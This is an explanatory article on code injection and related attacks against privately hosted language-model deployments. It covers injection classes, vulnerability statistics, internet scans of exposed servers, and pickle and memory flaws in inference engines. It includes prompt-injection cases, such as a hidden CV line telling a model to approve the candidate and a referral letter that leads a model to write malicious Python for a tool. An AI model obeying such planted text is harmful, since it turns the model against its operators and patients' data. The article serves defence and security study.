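# Code injection attacks on privately hosted large language models: how they work, and the data theft and tampering they allow

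## What does it mean to inject code into a privately hosted language model?

In a code injection attack, a program executes data from an attacker as instructions. These attacks are decades old and best known from websites and databases, but they also affect the software around large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. A privately hosted, or self-hosted, model is one that an organisation runs on servers or cloud machines it controls. It is usually an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, for anyone to download.

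Injecting code into a privately hosted language model means getting the software that runs the model to execute the attacker's code. The model's weights do nothing by themselves, so this software has to load them, feed them text and act on the output. The injected code has the same permissions as the software, and these can be broad on a server that handles confidential documents.

Organisations often host their own language model to protect confidential documents. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services*, give three motives for hosting a model in-house: data privacy, independence from an outside provider and freedom to customise. A firm that runs its own model doesn't have to trust a commercial chatbot company with its files, but it does have to secure everything around the model. Liu and colleagues point out that this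 can turn the intended benefit into a source of weakness.

### The parts of a deployment

A working system usually combines several open-source projects by different developers. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort these projects into a data layer, a model layer and an application layer. An invented example shows how the layers fit together. A hospital has a records assistant that answers staff questions about patients, and a doctor asks it whether a patient's kidney function has changed since a new prescription.

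The doctor types the question into the user interface, a web page that also displays the answer. This makes the doctor's browser part of the system too. Open WebUI and AnythingLLM are ready-made interfaces of this kind.

From there the question goes to the gateway, a server such as LiteLLM that routes requests to one or more models and holds their access keys. The hospital's gateway holds one key to its own model and another to a commercial model, which staff use for work that involves no patient data. Every request at the hospital passes through the gateway before it reaches the application, and the application's calls to the model go back through the gateway. Other organisations put the gateway only between the application and the model.

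The application controls what text the model receives. The hospital's developers built theirs on LangChain, a framework for connecting models to other software. Their application places a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the model) before the conversation, adds relevant records and sends all of it to the model. It also offers the model two tools, which are functions that the application runs when the model's output calls for them. One runs database queries written by the model. The other evaluates short Python expressions, also written by the model, for calculations such as a dose per kilogram of body weight.

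The next component is the inference engine, the software that loads the weights and computes the answers. Examples include vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama. The hospital's engine runs on a machine with graphics processors and accepts requests over the network, much as a web server does.

The engine reads its model from files that the hospital downloaded from a public repository. They include the weights, settings and a chat template, which is a short text with gaps for the system prompt and the messages. The template sets how the engine arranges them for the model.

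The last two parts hold the hospital's data, and the application may consult them several times while it answers one question. The document store contains discharge summaries, clinic letters and referral letters from outside practices. It is a vector database, such as Qdrant, which finds passages close in meaning to the question so that the application can copy them into the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The patient database is a conventional one, with names, medicines, allergies and test results. The application logs in to it with the same account for every user. That account can read every patient's record, and it can also write to the records because the assistant files draft notes.

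### Data that runs as instructions

A program carries out its instructions. It should only store, copy or compare its data. Code injection happens when the program confuses the two.

*CWE-94* is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It gives the example of a Python program that adds up numbers the user types, separated by commas. The program turns the typed text into a list by passing it to eval, a function that evaluates any text as Python. The programmer expected numbers, but the program doesn't check for them, so if a user types an expression that deletes files, Python deletes the files. Converting each item to a whole number fixes this, because anything else then causes an error.

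In that program, the user's input is the source, the point where outside data enters, and eval is the sink, the point where data takes effect. Automatic code scanners typically look for a path from a source to a sink. Many sinks are interpreters, programs that read text in some language and carry it out as instructions. Examples include the Python interpreter, the command shell, where administrators type commands to operate a server, and database engines, which interpret SQL, the standard language for database queries.

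Template engines and deserialisers are less obvious sinks. A template engine fills the gaps in a prepared text, as when a chat template receives the doctor's question. Many template languages allow calculations inside the gaps, so someone who controls part of the template may be able to write code there. A deserialiser rebuilds program objects from stored or transmitted bytes. MITRE's *CWE-502* describes how an object stored in Python's pickle format can specify the steps for rebuilding it, which can include starting another program. Loading the file is then enough to run the attacker's code.

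Remote code execution is the ability to run code of one's choice on someone else's machine over a network. Code injection is one way to gain that ability.

Six CWE classes matter most for the records assistant and systems like it:

| CWE | Common name | What acts on the attacker's data | How it could arise at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | Code injection | A programming language's interpreter | The calculation tool evaluates an expression that contains hostile Python |
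| 77 | Command injection | Any component that accepts commands | The application builds a command for the document store out of a user's search terms |
| 78 | Operating-system command injection | The command shell | A script puts an uploaded file's name into a shell command |
| 89 | SQL injection | The database engine | The application pastes a user's text into a query |
| 502 | Deserialisation of untrusted data | The routine that rebuilds objects | The inference engine loads a hostile model file |
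| 79 | Cross-site scripting | Another user's browser | The chat page displays an answer that contains a script |

CWE-78 is a narrower case of CWE-77. Many products have their own command languages, and MITRE warns that developers may not realise these are open to attack as well. Unlike the others, cross-site scripting runs in the browser of whoever opens the page, usually with that person's login, and may leave the server untouched. MITRE does not classify deserialisation as injection, but it shares a parent class with CWE-94, and the outcome on a server is often the same.

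Little of this is specific to AI. MITRE's *CWE-1448*, an April 2026 list of weaknesses relevant to AI products, has 17 entries. Thirteen are general software weaknesses, including every class in the table except SQL injection. One of the four AI-specific entries is prompt injection, which people often confuse with code injection.

### Prompt injection and where it meets code injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material the model reads, such as a document or web page. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruitment system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, which the model may do.

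This resembles code injection, because the system has again treated data as instructions. David C argues that the resemblance is misleading. A database engine processes queries and data differently, so programmers can keep them apart. With parameterised queries, the application sends the query and the user's input separately, and the engine never reads the input as SQL. A model has no equivalent division. It processes everything in its prompt as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can cause to misuse its privileges.

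MITRE, by contrast, classifies prompt injection (*CWE-1427*) as a subclass of command injection. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because MITRE groups weaknesses by the insecure behaviour that results, whether the cause lies in code, configuration or data, while David C is asking which fixes will last. Someone defending a system needs to know the latter, because a programmer can often fix a code injection flaw permanently but can only make prompt injection less likely or less harmful.

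Prompt injection can lead to code injection when an application passes a model's output to an interpreter. Suppose a referral letter in the hospital's document store contains hidden instructions. When a doctor asks about the patient, the application copies the letter into the prompt. The model follows the hidden instructions, which is prompt injection, and writes a malicious Python expression. The calculation tool then evaluates the expression, which is code injection. If the tool accepted only arithmetic, the letter could still distort the answer, but it could not run code on the server through that tool.

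Either attack can also occur alone. Text in a letter can cause the model to leave an allergy out of a summary without running any code, and a malformed network request can make the inference engine execute a command without using text to steer the model.

### Whether the attack needs the model

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities from LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities. An LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability is "triggered by the action of LLMs", so an attacker can exploit it only through something the model does. An LLM-ecosystem vulnerability is in the software around a model, and an attacker can exploit it without the model taking part.

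Ma and colleagues recognise three kinds of action. The model may write something that another program executes, such as a Python expression or a database query. It may choose a tool or supply the tool's inputs. Or its output may go to software that parses or displays it unsafely, such as a chat page that renders HTML from an answer without checking it for scripts.

Langroid, a framework for building applications on language models, had an in-the-loop flaw (CVE-2025-46725). An attacker could induce the model to put a malicious expression into a query plan, which Langroid then evaluated, potentially giving the attacker control of the machine. InvokeAI, an image-generation program, had an ecosystem flaw involving deserialisation (CVE-2024-12029). An attacker could exploit it by getting the program to load a malicious model file, without the model having to generate anything. Both flaws have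 fixes, and Ma and colleagues identified a fixed version for every vulnerability in their dataset, but servers that still run old versions remain exposed.

The classification applies to individual flaws, so one product can have both kinds, and a flaw in an AI project may have nothing to do with AI. A useful test is whether the attack would still work if the model returned only blank text. If it would, the flaw belongs to the ecosystem.

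The distinction also affects testing for flaws. An ecosystem flaw often produces the same result each time the same request is sent, but an in-the-loop attack depends on the model producing the right output, which may vary between runs of the same prompt. Ma and colleagues avoided this variation by replaying fixed malicious outputs when they tested repairs. This method shows whether the software behind the model is safe, but not how easily an attacker could get a live model to produce those outputs.

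### Where the attacker starts

What an attacker can attempt depends on what they can reach. There are four main positions:

- A stranger on the network has no account but can send requests to some part of the deployment. Liu and colleagues study this attacker, coming from the public internet. Someone who has already broken into another computer at the hospital is in much the same position.
- An ordinary user has a valid login, and can type prompts and perhaps upload files. At the hospital this could be a curious member of staff, or a criminal with a nurse's stolen password.
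- The author of a document the model reads needs no access to the system. An outside clinic that sends a referral letter has this position, and so does a patient whose email ends up in the document store. The author usually has to wait until somebody asks a question that brings the document into the prompt.
- A supplier of a model or package provides files that the hospital installs on purpose. The attacker may be the original supplier, or someone who has taken over the supplier's account. A firewall that blocks incoming connections is little help, because the hospital fetches the files itself.

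Official classifications make similar distinctions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. The OECD summary of NIST's taxonomy lists supply-chain attacks, direct prompt injection and indirect prompt injection separately.

The positions do not match the two kinds of vulnerability exactly. A stranger will usually look for ecosystem flaws in the gateway or the inference engine. A document's author mostly depends on the model, but a hostile file might instead attack the program that extracts its text, before the text reaches the model. Attackers can also move between positions. If the referral letter gets code running on the hospital's application server, its author can send requests from inside the network to an inference engine that the firewall had blocked from outside access.

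## How common are these weaknesses, and how many private deployments can outsiders reach?

Some researchers count the publicly reported flaws in software for running language models. Others search the internet for servers that run this software and test which ones a stranger could use. Neither method gives the share of all private deployments that an attacker could break into, because nobody has a complete list of these deployments.

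### Counts of known flaws

Wang and colleagues gathered 4,157 vulnerability reports from public databases, security companies and huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software. They discarded duplicates, reports on unrelated software and reports from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They read the remaining 597 by hand and kept 529 flaws in 77 open-source projects.

They classed 431 of these flaws (81.5%) as traditional. Path traversal, in which a manipulated file path gives access to files outside the intended folder, accounted for 121 and injection for 91. The other 98 (18.5%) were LLM-specific, arising from features such as model files, prompt templates and generated text. Twenty-eight of the 98 were deserialisation flaws in how software loaded model files. Only 24 involved software that trusted the model's output too much. Of those 24, 11 led to code or command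 injection and five to injected database queries.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower source, security advisories published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. It examined the 295 that contained keywords such as "llm", "ollama" or "langchain". Code injection (CWE-94) was the most common class, with 24 advisories, or about 8%. Deserialisation and command injection (CWE-77) followed with 22 each, then operating-system command injection and cross-site scripting with 19 each. About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

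Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of implementation weakness. This is limited evidence that none exists, because whoever files an advisory picks its label from the existing CWE list and would probably give a new kind of mistake the nearest old label. The researchers also sorted a sample of 100 advisories using a list of ten LLM risks kept by the security non-profit OWASP. Prompt injection played a part in 18 of the advisories, which the CWE labels alone had not shown.

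Ma and colleagues studied how often an attack needs the model. They searched three vulnerability databases for all records matching the 230 open-source components listed on huntr and found 2,888 after removing duplicates. Five researchers labelled the records by hand. They judged 2,772 to be unrelated to language models, 75 to be LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities and 41 to be LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. In 20 of the 41, the application executed code or an expression that the model had written. Seven involved generated database queries, seven involved tools and seven involved software that displayed or parsed the model's output unsafely.

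### Why the shares differ

The three studies give very different impressions of how much of the problem is special to language models:

| Study | What the researchers counted | What they tied to language models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifat and colleagues | 295 advisories that mention LLM-related terms | 226 on packages built around language models | 77% |
| Wang and colleagues | 529 flaws in 77 LLM-related projects | 98 that arise from features peculiar to LLM systems | 18.5% |
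| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 records on 230 AI components | 41 that an attacker can exploit only through the model's actions | 1.4% |

Most of the difference comes from definitions. For example, a flaw might let a hostile model file run code when the hospital's inference engine loads it. Wang and colleagues would call this flaw LLM-specific because it concerns a model file. Ma and colleagues would put it in the ecosystem group, as they did with a similar flaw in InvokeAI. The GitHub advisories would probably list it as ordinary deserialisation (CWE-502).

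The share also depends on which flaws are included in the total. Applying Ma and colleagues' test to Wang and colleagues' data would leave roughly the 24 flaws in the handling of generated output, or 4.5% of 529. The 1.4% figure is lower partly because the 2,888 records include so many flaws unrelated to language models. Ma and colleagues also found that only 11 of the 1,229 flaws in an older dataset needed a model, which is under 1%. The share was higher in the sample of 100 advisories, 18 of which involved prompt injection, but that sample left out unrelated packages. The researchers were also labelling risks, which is a looser test than showing that an attack cannot work without the model.

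So most reported flaws in this software are of familiar kinds, and an attacker can exploit them without steering the model. In-the-loop flaws may still be more common in practice than in these counts, because public databases cover software that is distributed to others. A flaw in the hospital's own calculation tool would probably never get a CVE number. Bounties also influence what people look for, and 348 of the 529 flaws in the study by Wang and colleagues came from huntr, a bug bounty platform.

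In-the-loop flaws seem to be more severe than other flaws. Ma and colleagues report that 21 of the 41 (51.2%) were rated critical. It is unclear how much higher this share is than for other flaws, because the paper gives two sets of figures. In the abstract, it is 15.5 percentage points higher than for ecosystem flaws and 30.3 points higher than for conventional ones. In the body, the gaps are 28.8 and 35.1 points. The body's figures are averages over several datasets, so the abstract may use a different comparison, but the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. Both sets show a higher critical share for in-the-loop flaws, but with only 41 of them, reclassifying one would change that share by more than two points.

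### What an internet scan measures

Search engines such as FOFA, Shodan and Censys catalogue servers that accept connections from the internet. Researchers can look up a product by features such as its page title and get a list of server addresses. Many of these are out of date, so the researchers check which servers still respond. They then send requests to the product's endpoints, the URLs that handle particular tasks such as listing its models or generating text.

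Liu and colleagues automated these steps in a framework called LENS. When they ran it in August 2025, it found 71,249 targets across 16 platforms. It missed many more, because FOFA returns at most 9,999 results per search and listed 384,588 entries for Ollama alone. Removing dead and duplicate entries left about 24,900 live targets. Of these, 54.1% gave a response showing that at least one endpoint existed. Of that group, 75%, or about 41% of all live targets, let the researchers use an endpoint without authentication.

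This figure overstates how many systems were open to strangers. A target counted if it had one usable endpoint, and the researchers' criteria treated a working sign-in page as usable. Open WebUI and Dify, a platform for building applications on language models, made up 91% of the targets in this group. Liu and colleagues checked whether they could get into the interface itself without logging in. They found no Dify targets that allowed this, and only 35 of the 4,448 Open WebUI targets that responded did.

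### What the percentages are percentages of

The most alarming figures from LENS describe small groups of servers, and they shrink when one divides by all live targets for the same product:

| Weakness | Targets affected | Share of the narrower group | Share of all live targets for that product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama: a stranger can replace a model under its own name | 417 | 97% of 430 that responded | 23% of 1,811 |
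| Dify: the database accepts the default login | 217 | 60.6% of 358 with the database port open | 3.5% of 6,136 |
| AnythingLLM: the interface opens without a login | 48 | 20.2% of 238 that responded | 4.6% of 1,047 |
| SillyTavern, a chat interface: the same | 34 | 1.6% of 2,120 that responded | 0.8% of 4,181 |
| Open WebUI: the same | 35 | 0.8% of 4,448 that responded | 0.6% of 5,896 |

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. The 97% means that a stranger who can reach Ollama's endpoints can almost always tamper with its models, so an administrator who finds those endpoints open should assume that the models are exposed to tampering. The 23% better indicates what share of the live Ollama targets had this problem.

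Only 358 of 6,136 live Dify targets (5.8%) had opened the database port to the internet, but most of those had also kept the default login, which anyone could read in Dify's public source code. The database holds user accounts, conversation logs and the documents the application consults.

This weakness can also lead to code execution. Dify's database engine, PostgreSQL, lets its most privileged account run operating-system commands. Liu and colleagues used this to get a command shell on a server that a volunteer had set up for the study. PostgreSQL's developers consider this an intended feature and have not patched it, so the remedy is to change the password and close the port.

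The volunteers' servers also help explain why the products differ so much. The volunteers, who all had at least a master's degree in a computing field, followed online tutorials to install the latest versions of six products and opened them to the internet. Strangers could submit prompts to the two inference engines, Ollama and vLLM, but the four products with a web interface rejected all such requests.

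### Why LENS disagrees with an earlier scan

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA four months before LENS. They found 320,102 services across 15 products and probed samples from most of the products. Their results for the two most common products are almost the reverse of those from LENS. Of the Ollama servers, 309 of 384 (80%) responded without authentication, compared with 23% in LENS. Of the Open WebUI servers, 2 of 381 (0.5%) did, compared with 71% in LENS.

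Liu and colleagues suggest that their stricter criteria, better methods of identifying products and larger sample could account for the difference. The stricter criteria may explain part of the drop for Ollama, because they say the earlier study counted any response as a sign of open access, while they excluded blank replies and error messages. Sample size explains little, because a sample of 384 has a margin of error of about five percentage points and the gap for Ollama is 57 points.

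The figure for Open WebUI probably went up because the researchers tested different endpoints; stricter criteria cannot explain an increase. Hou and colleagues tested nine endpoints for Open WebUI, taken from its official documentation. LENS tested 19, including one that reports basic settings, such as whether the login is switched on. A server that shows its settings to any visitor but requires a password for everything else would count as open in LENS and mostly closed in the earlier scan.

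LENS may also understate the figure for Ollama. It counted a server as live if the server returned almost any response, even a "page not found" error. About three-quarters of the Ollama targets counted as live had no reachable endpoint, and some may no longer have been running Ollama.

Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes a 2026 scan by the security company Intruder, whose findings The Hacker News (2026) published in May. Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers, and 31% replied without asking for a login. Of more than 12,000 Open WebUI servers, only 24 (0.2%) lacked authentication. The Ollama result is close to the one from LENS. The Open WebUI result is close to the one from Hou and colleagues and to the 0.6% that LENS found when it tested for entry without a login. Together, these results suggest that a quarter to a third of the Ollama servers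 in these catalogues will run a stranger's prompt, while well under 1% of Open WebUI servers will let a stranger in.

Intruder also looked at Flowise and Langflow, two tools for building automated workflows around a model. At least 92 of some 2,650 Flowise servers were open, as were 25 of about 300 Langflow servers. Some of the open systems belonged to government, marketing and finance organisations. Marr describes one Flowise server where visitors could reach tools for writing files and interpreting code, and thinks an attacker could probably have used them to run code on the machine, though Intruder did not try this. Intruder found its targets by looking for web addresses that begin with words such as "ai" or "llm", so its counts exclude servers with less obvious names.

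### Servers that run outdated software

A server that requires a password can still be vulnerable if its software has a known flaw. To estimate how often this happens, Wang and colleagues selected 233 of their 529 flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely, in 21 projects, and searched FOFA for servers running those projects. The search returned 353,211 servers, of which 63,243 were still live. The researchers compared the version number that each live server reported with the versions known to be affected. By this test, 28,870 live servers (45.6%) had at least one of the flaws, and the average affected server had between four and five.

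Three products accounted for 91.6% of the affected servers:

| Product | Live servers | Running a version with a known remote flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
| Dify | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |
| Ollama | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |

Open WebUI therefore looks much worse by this measure than by the login test. The two results are compatible because a product can ship with login turned on and still need frequent security updates.

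Wang and colleagues did not try to exploit the flaws, so 45.6% is an estimate of how many servers ran affected versions, not how many an attacker could have taken over. Some of the flaws may work only for a user with a valid login, or only when a particular feature is on. LENS made a similar comparison and got a lower figure, with 22.5% of its targets exposed to known CVEs. It used 116 CVEs in eight products, which probably explains some of the gap.

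Keeping up with updates can also be hard. Intruder checked one AI tool, which Marr does not name, and found serious known flaws on more than 90% of its servers. A week later, somebody had discovered a new remote code execution flaw in the tool, and none of the servers had the fix.

### Gateways with a default key

Version checks miss another common problem, software that works as designed but is configured unsafely. The clearest evidence concerns the gateway LiteLLM. Its master key is the administrator's password, and the setup guide contains an example value that operators are supposed to replace.

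The cloud security company Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% accepted the example key from the guide or needed no key (Shriki, 2026, *Off Guard*). Wiz ran the scan in February 2026 and found 294 affected gateways, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). The operators of 191 had set no key, so those gateways would have accepted anything. The other 103 still used the example key.

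Anyone with administrator access can reach all the gateway's model keys. An administrator could also run code on the server in versions with the flaws that Wiz reported, which LiteLLM has since patched. Operators can replace the example key without updating the software. As of September 9, 2026, the setup guide still showed the example value, with a comment to change it.

Vulnerability databases will usually miss this kind of weakness. LiteLLM's security policy, for example, does not count attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as leaving out the master key, as vulnerabilities. The 294 gateways could have been running fully updated software, in which case they would have passed a version check.

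There is no more recent figure. Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 apparent LiteLLM gateways, but most seemed to be test systems or honeypots (decoy servers that security researchers set up to observe attackers), so a percentage based on that total would have meant little.

### How many servers are exposed at any one time

Honeypots are one reason published totals vary so much. *Ollama Drama*, a 2025 analysis by the search engine company Censys, examined machines that appeared to run Ollama and found that many in Amazon's cloud also seemed to offer dozens of unrelated services, which real servers rarely do. After excluding every machine with more than 45 services, Censys counted about 10,600 exposed Ollama services.

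The count also depends on how long the search lasts. In *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, the security company SentinelLABS and Censys tracked Ollama servers for 293 days and recorded 175,108 different hosts. Many of these came and went during that time. Only a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity, and 36% of all hosts appeared just once. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a researcher who publishes as insecurestack found about 25,000 Ollama servers through Shodan in April 2026, close to the size of that core.

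Many of these machines probably don't belong to organisations. SentinelLABS traced 56% of the hosts to fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so in most cases somebody must have changed that setting, perhaps without realising that anyone on the internet could then use it.

Some exposed systems handle sensitive work. Several of the replies to Intruder's one-word prompt came from assistants that appeared to serve a medical purpose. Marr writes that the team stopped there on ethical grounds, so it is unknown how many of these assistants held patient data.

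### Deployments behind a firewall

All these scans cover only servers that accept connections from the public internet. Liu and colleagues point out that companies usually keep their AI services behind firewalls or on private networks. Individuals, research institutions and start-ups are more likely to skip this protection because it takes effort to set up.

If the hospital's firewall blocks outside connections to the records assistant, the assistant will not appear in FOFA or Shodan, so it is missing from both the count of vulnerable servers and the total. The 41% from LENS and the 45.6% from Wang and colleagues describe only servers reachable from the internet, and there is no good way to convert them into a figure for hospitals or banks. Servers behind firewalls could be more secure, since organisations with strict network rules often have security staff who install updates, or less secure,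 because an administrator who trusts the firewall may see less need for a password. These studies test neither possibility.

A missing password or outdated software still matters behind a firewall, because the firewall doesn't block ordinary users or an intruder already on the hospital's network.

Data from inside organisations is scarce. Wiz can see its customers' cloud accounts, and Shriki reports that LiteLLM is in about a third of the cloud environments in Wiz's data. But the published figure for default keys covers only gateways on the public internet.

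## How can a network request make the serving software run an attacker's code?

The hospital's inference engine, gateway and application all accept requests over the network. Some requests can make programs like these run an attacker's code before the model processes any text. The flaws that allow this are LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities, and most have one of three causes: the program rebuilds objects from bytes sent by a stranger, writes data to the wrong place in memory, or lets unauthorized people use a feature that runs code.

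### Why inference engines exchange pickled objects

A large model often doesn't fit on one graphics processor, so the engine divides the work among several processes, sometimes on different machines. These processes send each other requests, settings and the locations of stored results. Many engines do this with ZeroMQ, a library that carries messages between programs. ZeroMQ transports bytes, so the sender has to convert each Python object into bytes and the receiver has to rebuild it.

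Python's pickle format can handle almost any object, but loading a pickle can run code. An attacker who can send a pickle to a process that loads it can therefore make that process run a command. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, strongly discourages using pickle and suggests formats such as JSON, which hold only data.

Checking the object after loading it doesn't help, because any hostile instruction will already have run. According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, the inference engine LMDeploy checked the type of certain messages from other machines only after Python had loaded the pickle.

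### How one mistake spread

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found this weakness in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack accepted ZeroMQ messages without checking who sent them and loaded them as pickles. Meta fixed the flaw (CVE-2024-50050) in October 2024 by switching to JSON.

Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied some of it between projects. SGLang's vulnerable file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ in 2025. Oligo found the flaw at Meta first, but the copying it traced starts with vLLM, so the other projects may not have got the code from Meta.

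The projects fixed the flaw in different ways. vLLM's developers switched the default to a newer engine that lacks the flaw (CVE-2025-30165), so installations still using the old engine may be exposed. Modular fixed its version of the flaw (CVE-2025-60455) by replacing pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format. According to GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability*, the fix is in version 25.6, and the flaw mattered only when an experimental caching option was on.

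To fix CVE-2025-23254, Nvidia added an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver can then reject messages from anyone who doesn't have the key. But an attacker who steals the key, perhaps by breaking into one of the machines, might still be able to send a malicious pickle.

When Oligo published its findings, Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable, and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

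### Repeated repairs to SGLang

Several more pickle flaws have since been reported in SGLang. In March 2026, CERT/CC described two in optional modules, one for generating images and other media and one for dividing work between machines (CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060). A third was in a script for replaying crash records (CVE-2026-3989). Version 0.5.10 fixed all three. In July, *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described another in an optional backup subsystem.

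On 30 July, CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws. It had not managed to coordinate with the maintainers, and no patches were available. One of the flaws (CVE-2026-15969) was in the endpoint for loading a LoRA adapter, a small set of adjustments to a model's weights. SGLang checked incoming pickles against a denylist, a list of what a pickle may not use. The list was incomplete, so an attacker could get past it and run commands without logging in. Denylists are a weak defence here because developers have to think of every dangerous function a pickle might call.

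At that time, SGLang also still used pickle by default to send data between its own processes, though its developers had started replacing it with MessagePack. CERT/CC advised operators to turn off the setting that enables pickle.

Version 1.0.0, released on 4 December 2026, requires an administrator's key for tasks such as loading LoRA adapters, according to the Korean release guide *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (Park, 2026). This should keep people without the key from using the endpoint that CERT/CC described, but it does not fill the gaps in the denylist, so someone with the key might still be able to run code. Two other security changes were not included in the release. One blocks media links to private network addresses, which would limit another of the July flaws (CVE-2026-15974), in which an image link could make SGLang retrieve internal files and pages.

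### LMCache and LightLLM

LMCache speeds up engines such as vLLM by storing intermediate results for text the model has already processed. In multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server that several engine processes share. On 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed that this server unpickled part of a message before checking the message's type (CVE-2026-105192). A single message could run commands with LMCache's permissions (The Hacker News, *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely*, 2026). LMCache ran as root, the account with the most privileges, in the project's official container images. No fixed version was available when JFrog disclosed the flaw.

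A fix for LMCache followed within nine days. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a vulnerability database entry of 16 October, lists 0.5.6 as the first safe version. According to the entry's AI-generated analysis, LMCache now accepts only data types on a permitted list in MessagePack, and its containers no longer run as root.

LightLLM, another inference engine, had a similar flaw (CVE-2026-90919) in its configuration server, where other parts of the system register. One endpoint unpickled the first message from any client that connected, without requiring a login. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026), dated 14 September, lists all versions up to 1.2.0 as affected and no fixed version. No fix seems to have come out by early December 2026, so operators should restrict access to that server to the machines that need it.

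This was not LightLLM's first such flaw. VulnCheck's *LightLLM <= 1.1.0 PD Mode Unsafe Deserialization RCE* describes the same mistake in a mode where separate machines read the prompt and generate the answer. Researchers also found it in the inference engine KTransformers, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-26210*, and in AITER, a library for AMD's graphics processors, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121*. The table gives the patch status of the pickle flaws with 2026 CVE numbers that an attacker could exploit through a message between processes or machines:

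| Software | CVE | What has to be in use | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060 | Media generation or divided processing | Fixed in 0.5.10 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-14890 | The backup subsystem | Developers were replacing pickle in July 2026; no fixed version listed then |
| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | Serving divided between machines | Fixed in 0.16.0 |
| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | Multiprocess mode | Fixed in 0.5.6 |
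| LightLLM | CVE-2026-26220 | Separate machines for prompts and answers | Affects versions up to 1.1.0; no fixed version listed |
| LightLLM | CVE-2026-90919 | The configuration server | Affects versions up to 1.2.0; no known fix |
| KTransformers | CVE-2026-26210 | A mode called balance_serve | Affects versions up to 0.5.3; no fixed version listed |
| AITER | CVE-2026-49121 | Its message queue between machines | Affects versions up to 0.1.14; no fixed version listed |

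In every case the attacker must also be able to reach the port where the program listens for these messages. Pickles in model files are dangerous for the same reason, but the victim loads the attacker's file, so the attacker doesn't need to reach a port.

### Memory errors in llama.cpp

The inference engine llama.cpp is written in C and C++, where a program generally has to do its own checks that it writes only to memory it has set aside. If a check is missing or wrong, the program can overwrite other memory, an error called an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). Often this just crashes the program, but an attacker who controls the data and where it is written may be able to change which instructions run next, and so run their own code.

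CVE-2026-137567 is a flaw of this kind in llama.cpp's optional remote procedure call (RPC) server, which lets one machine hand part of a model's calculations to another. Clients can ask the server to copy tensors, the arrays of numbers that models calculate with. The server normally checked that a copy would stay within the right area of memory, but skipped the check if the destination tensor had no elements.

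An attacker also needs to know which memory addresses to target. Operating systems usually make this difficult by placing a program's data at unpredictable addresses, but the RPC server gave any client the starting addresses of its memory areas. According to the US National Vulnerability Database description reproduced in ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), an attacker could combine the two weaknesses to crash the server or execute code without logging in.

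The flaw affects only builds b11450 to b12657, and only machines running the RPC server are exposed. The developers fixed it in build b12658, released on 24 November 2026. The security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw two days later (Faisal, 2026, *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*). Faisal found no reports of attacks and no public exploit code at that time.

The RPC server had similar flaws before. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026), a flaw from April 2026 made the server skip its memory checks when one field of a message was zero, and build b8492 fixed it. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026), another flaw could make the server use memory it had already released, and build b8585 fixed it. The November flaw first appeared in a later build than either fix, so it affected operators who had updated.

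Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) describes another failure to validate input in the RPC server. The report may have gone unanswered, since GitHub closed it automatically because of inactivity, and the entry lists no fix.

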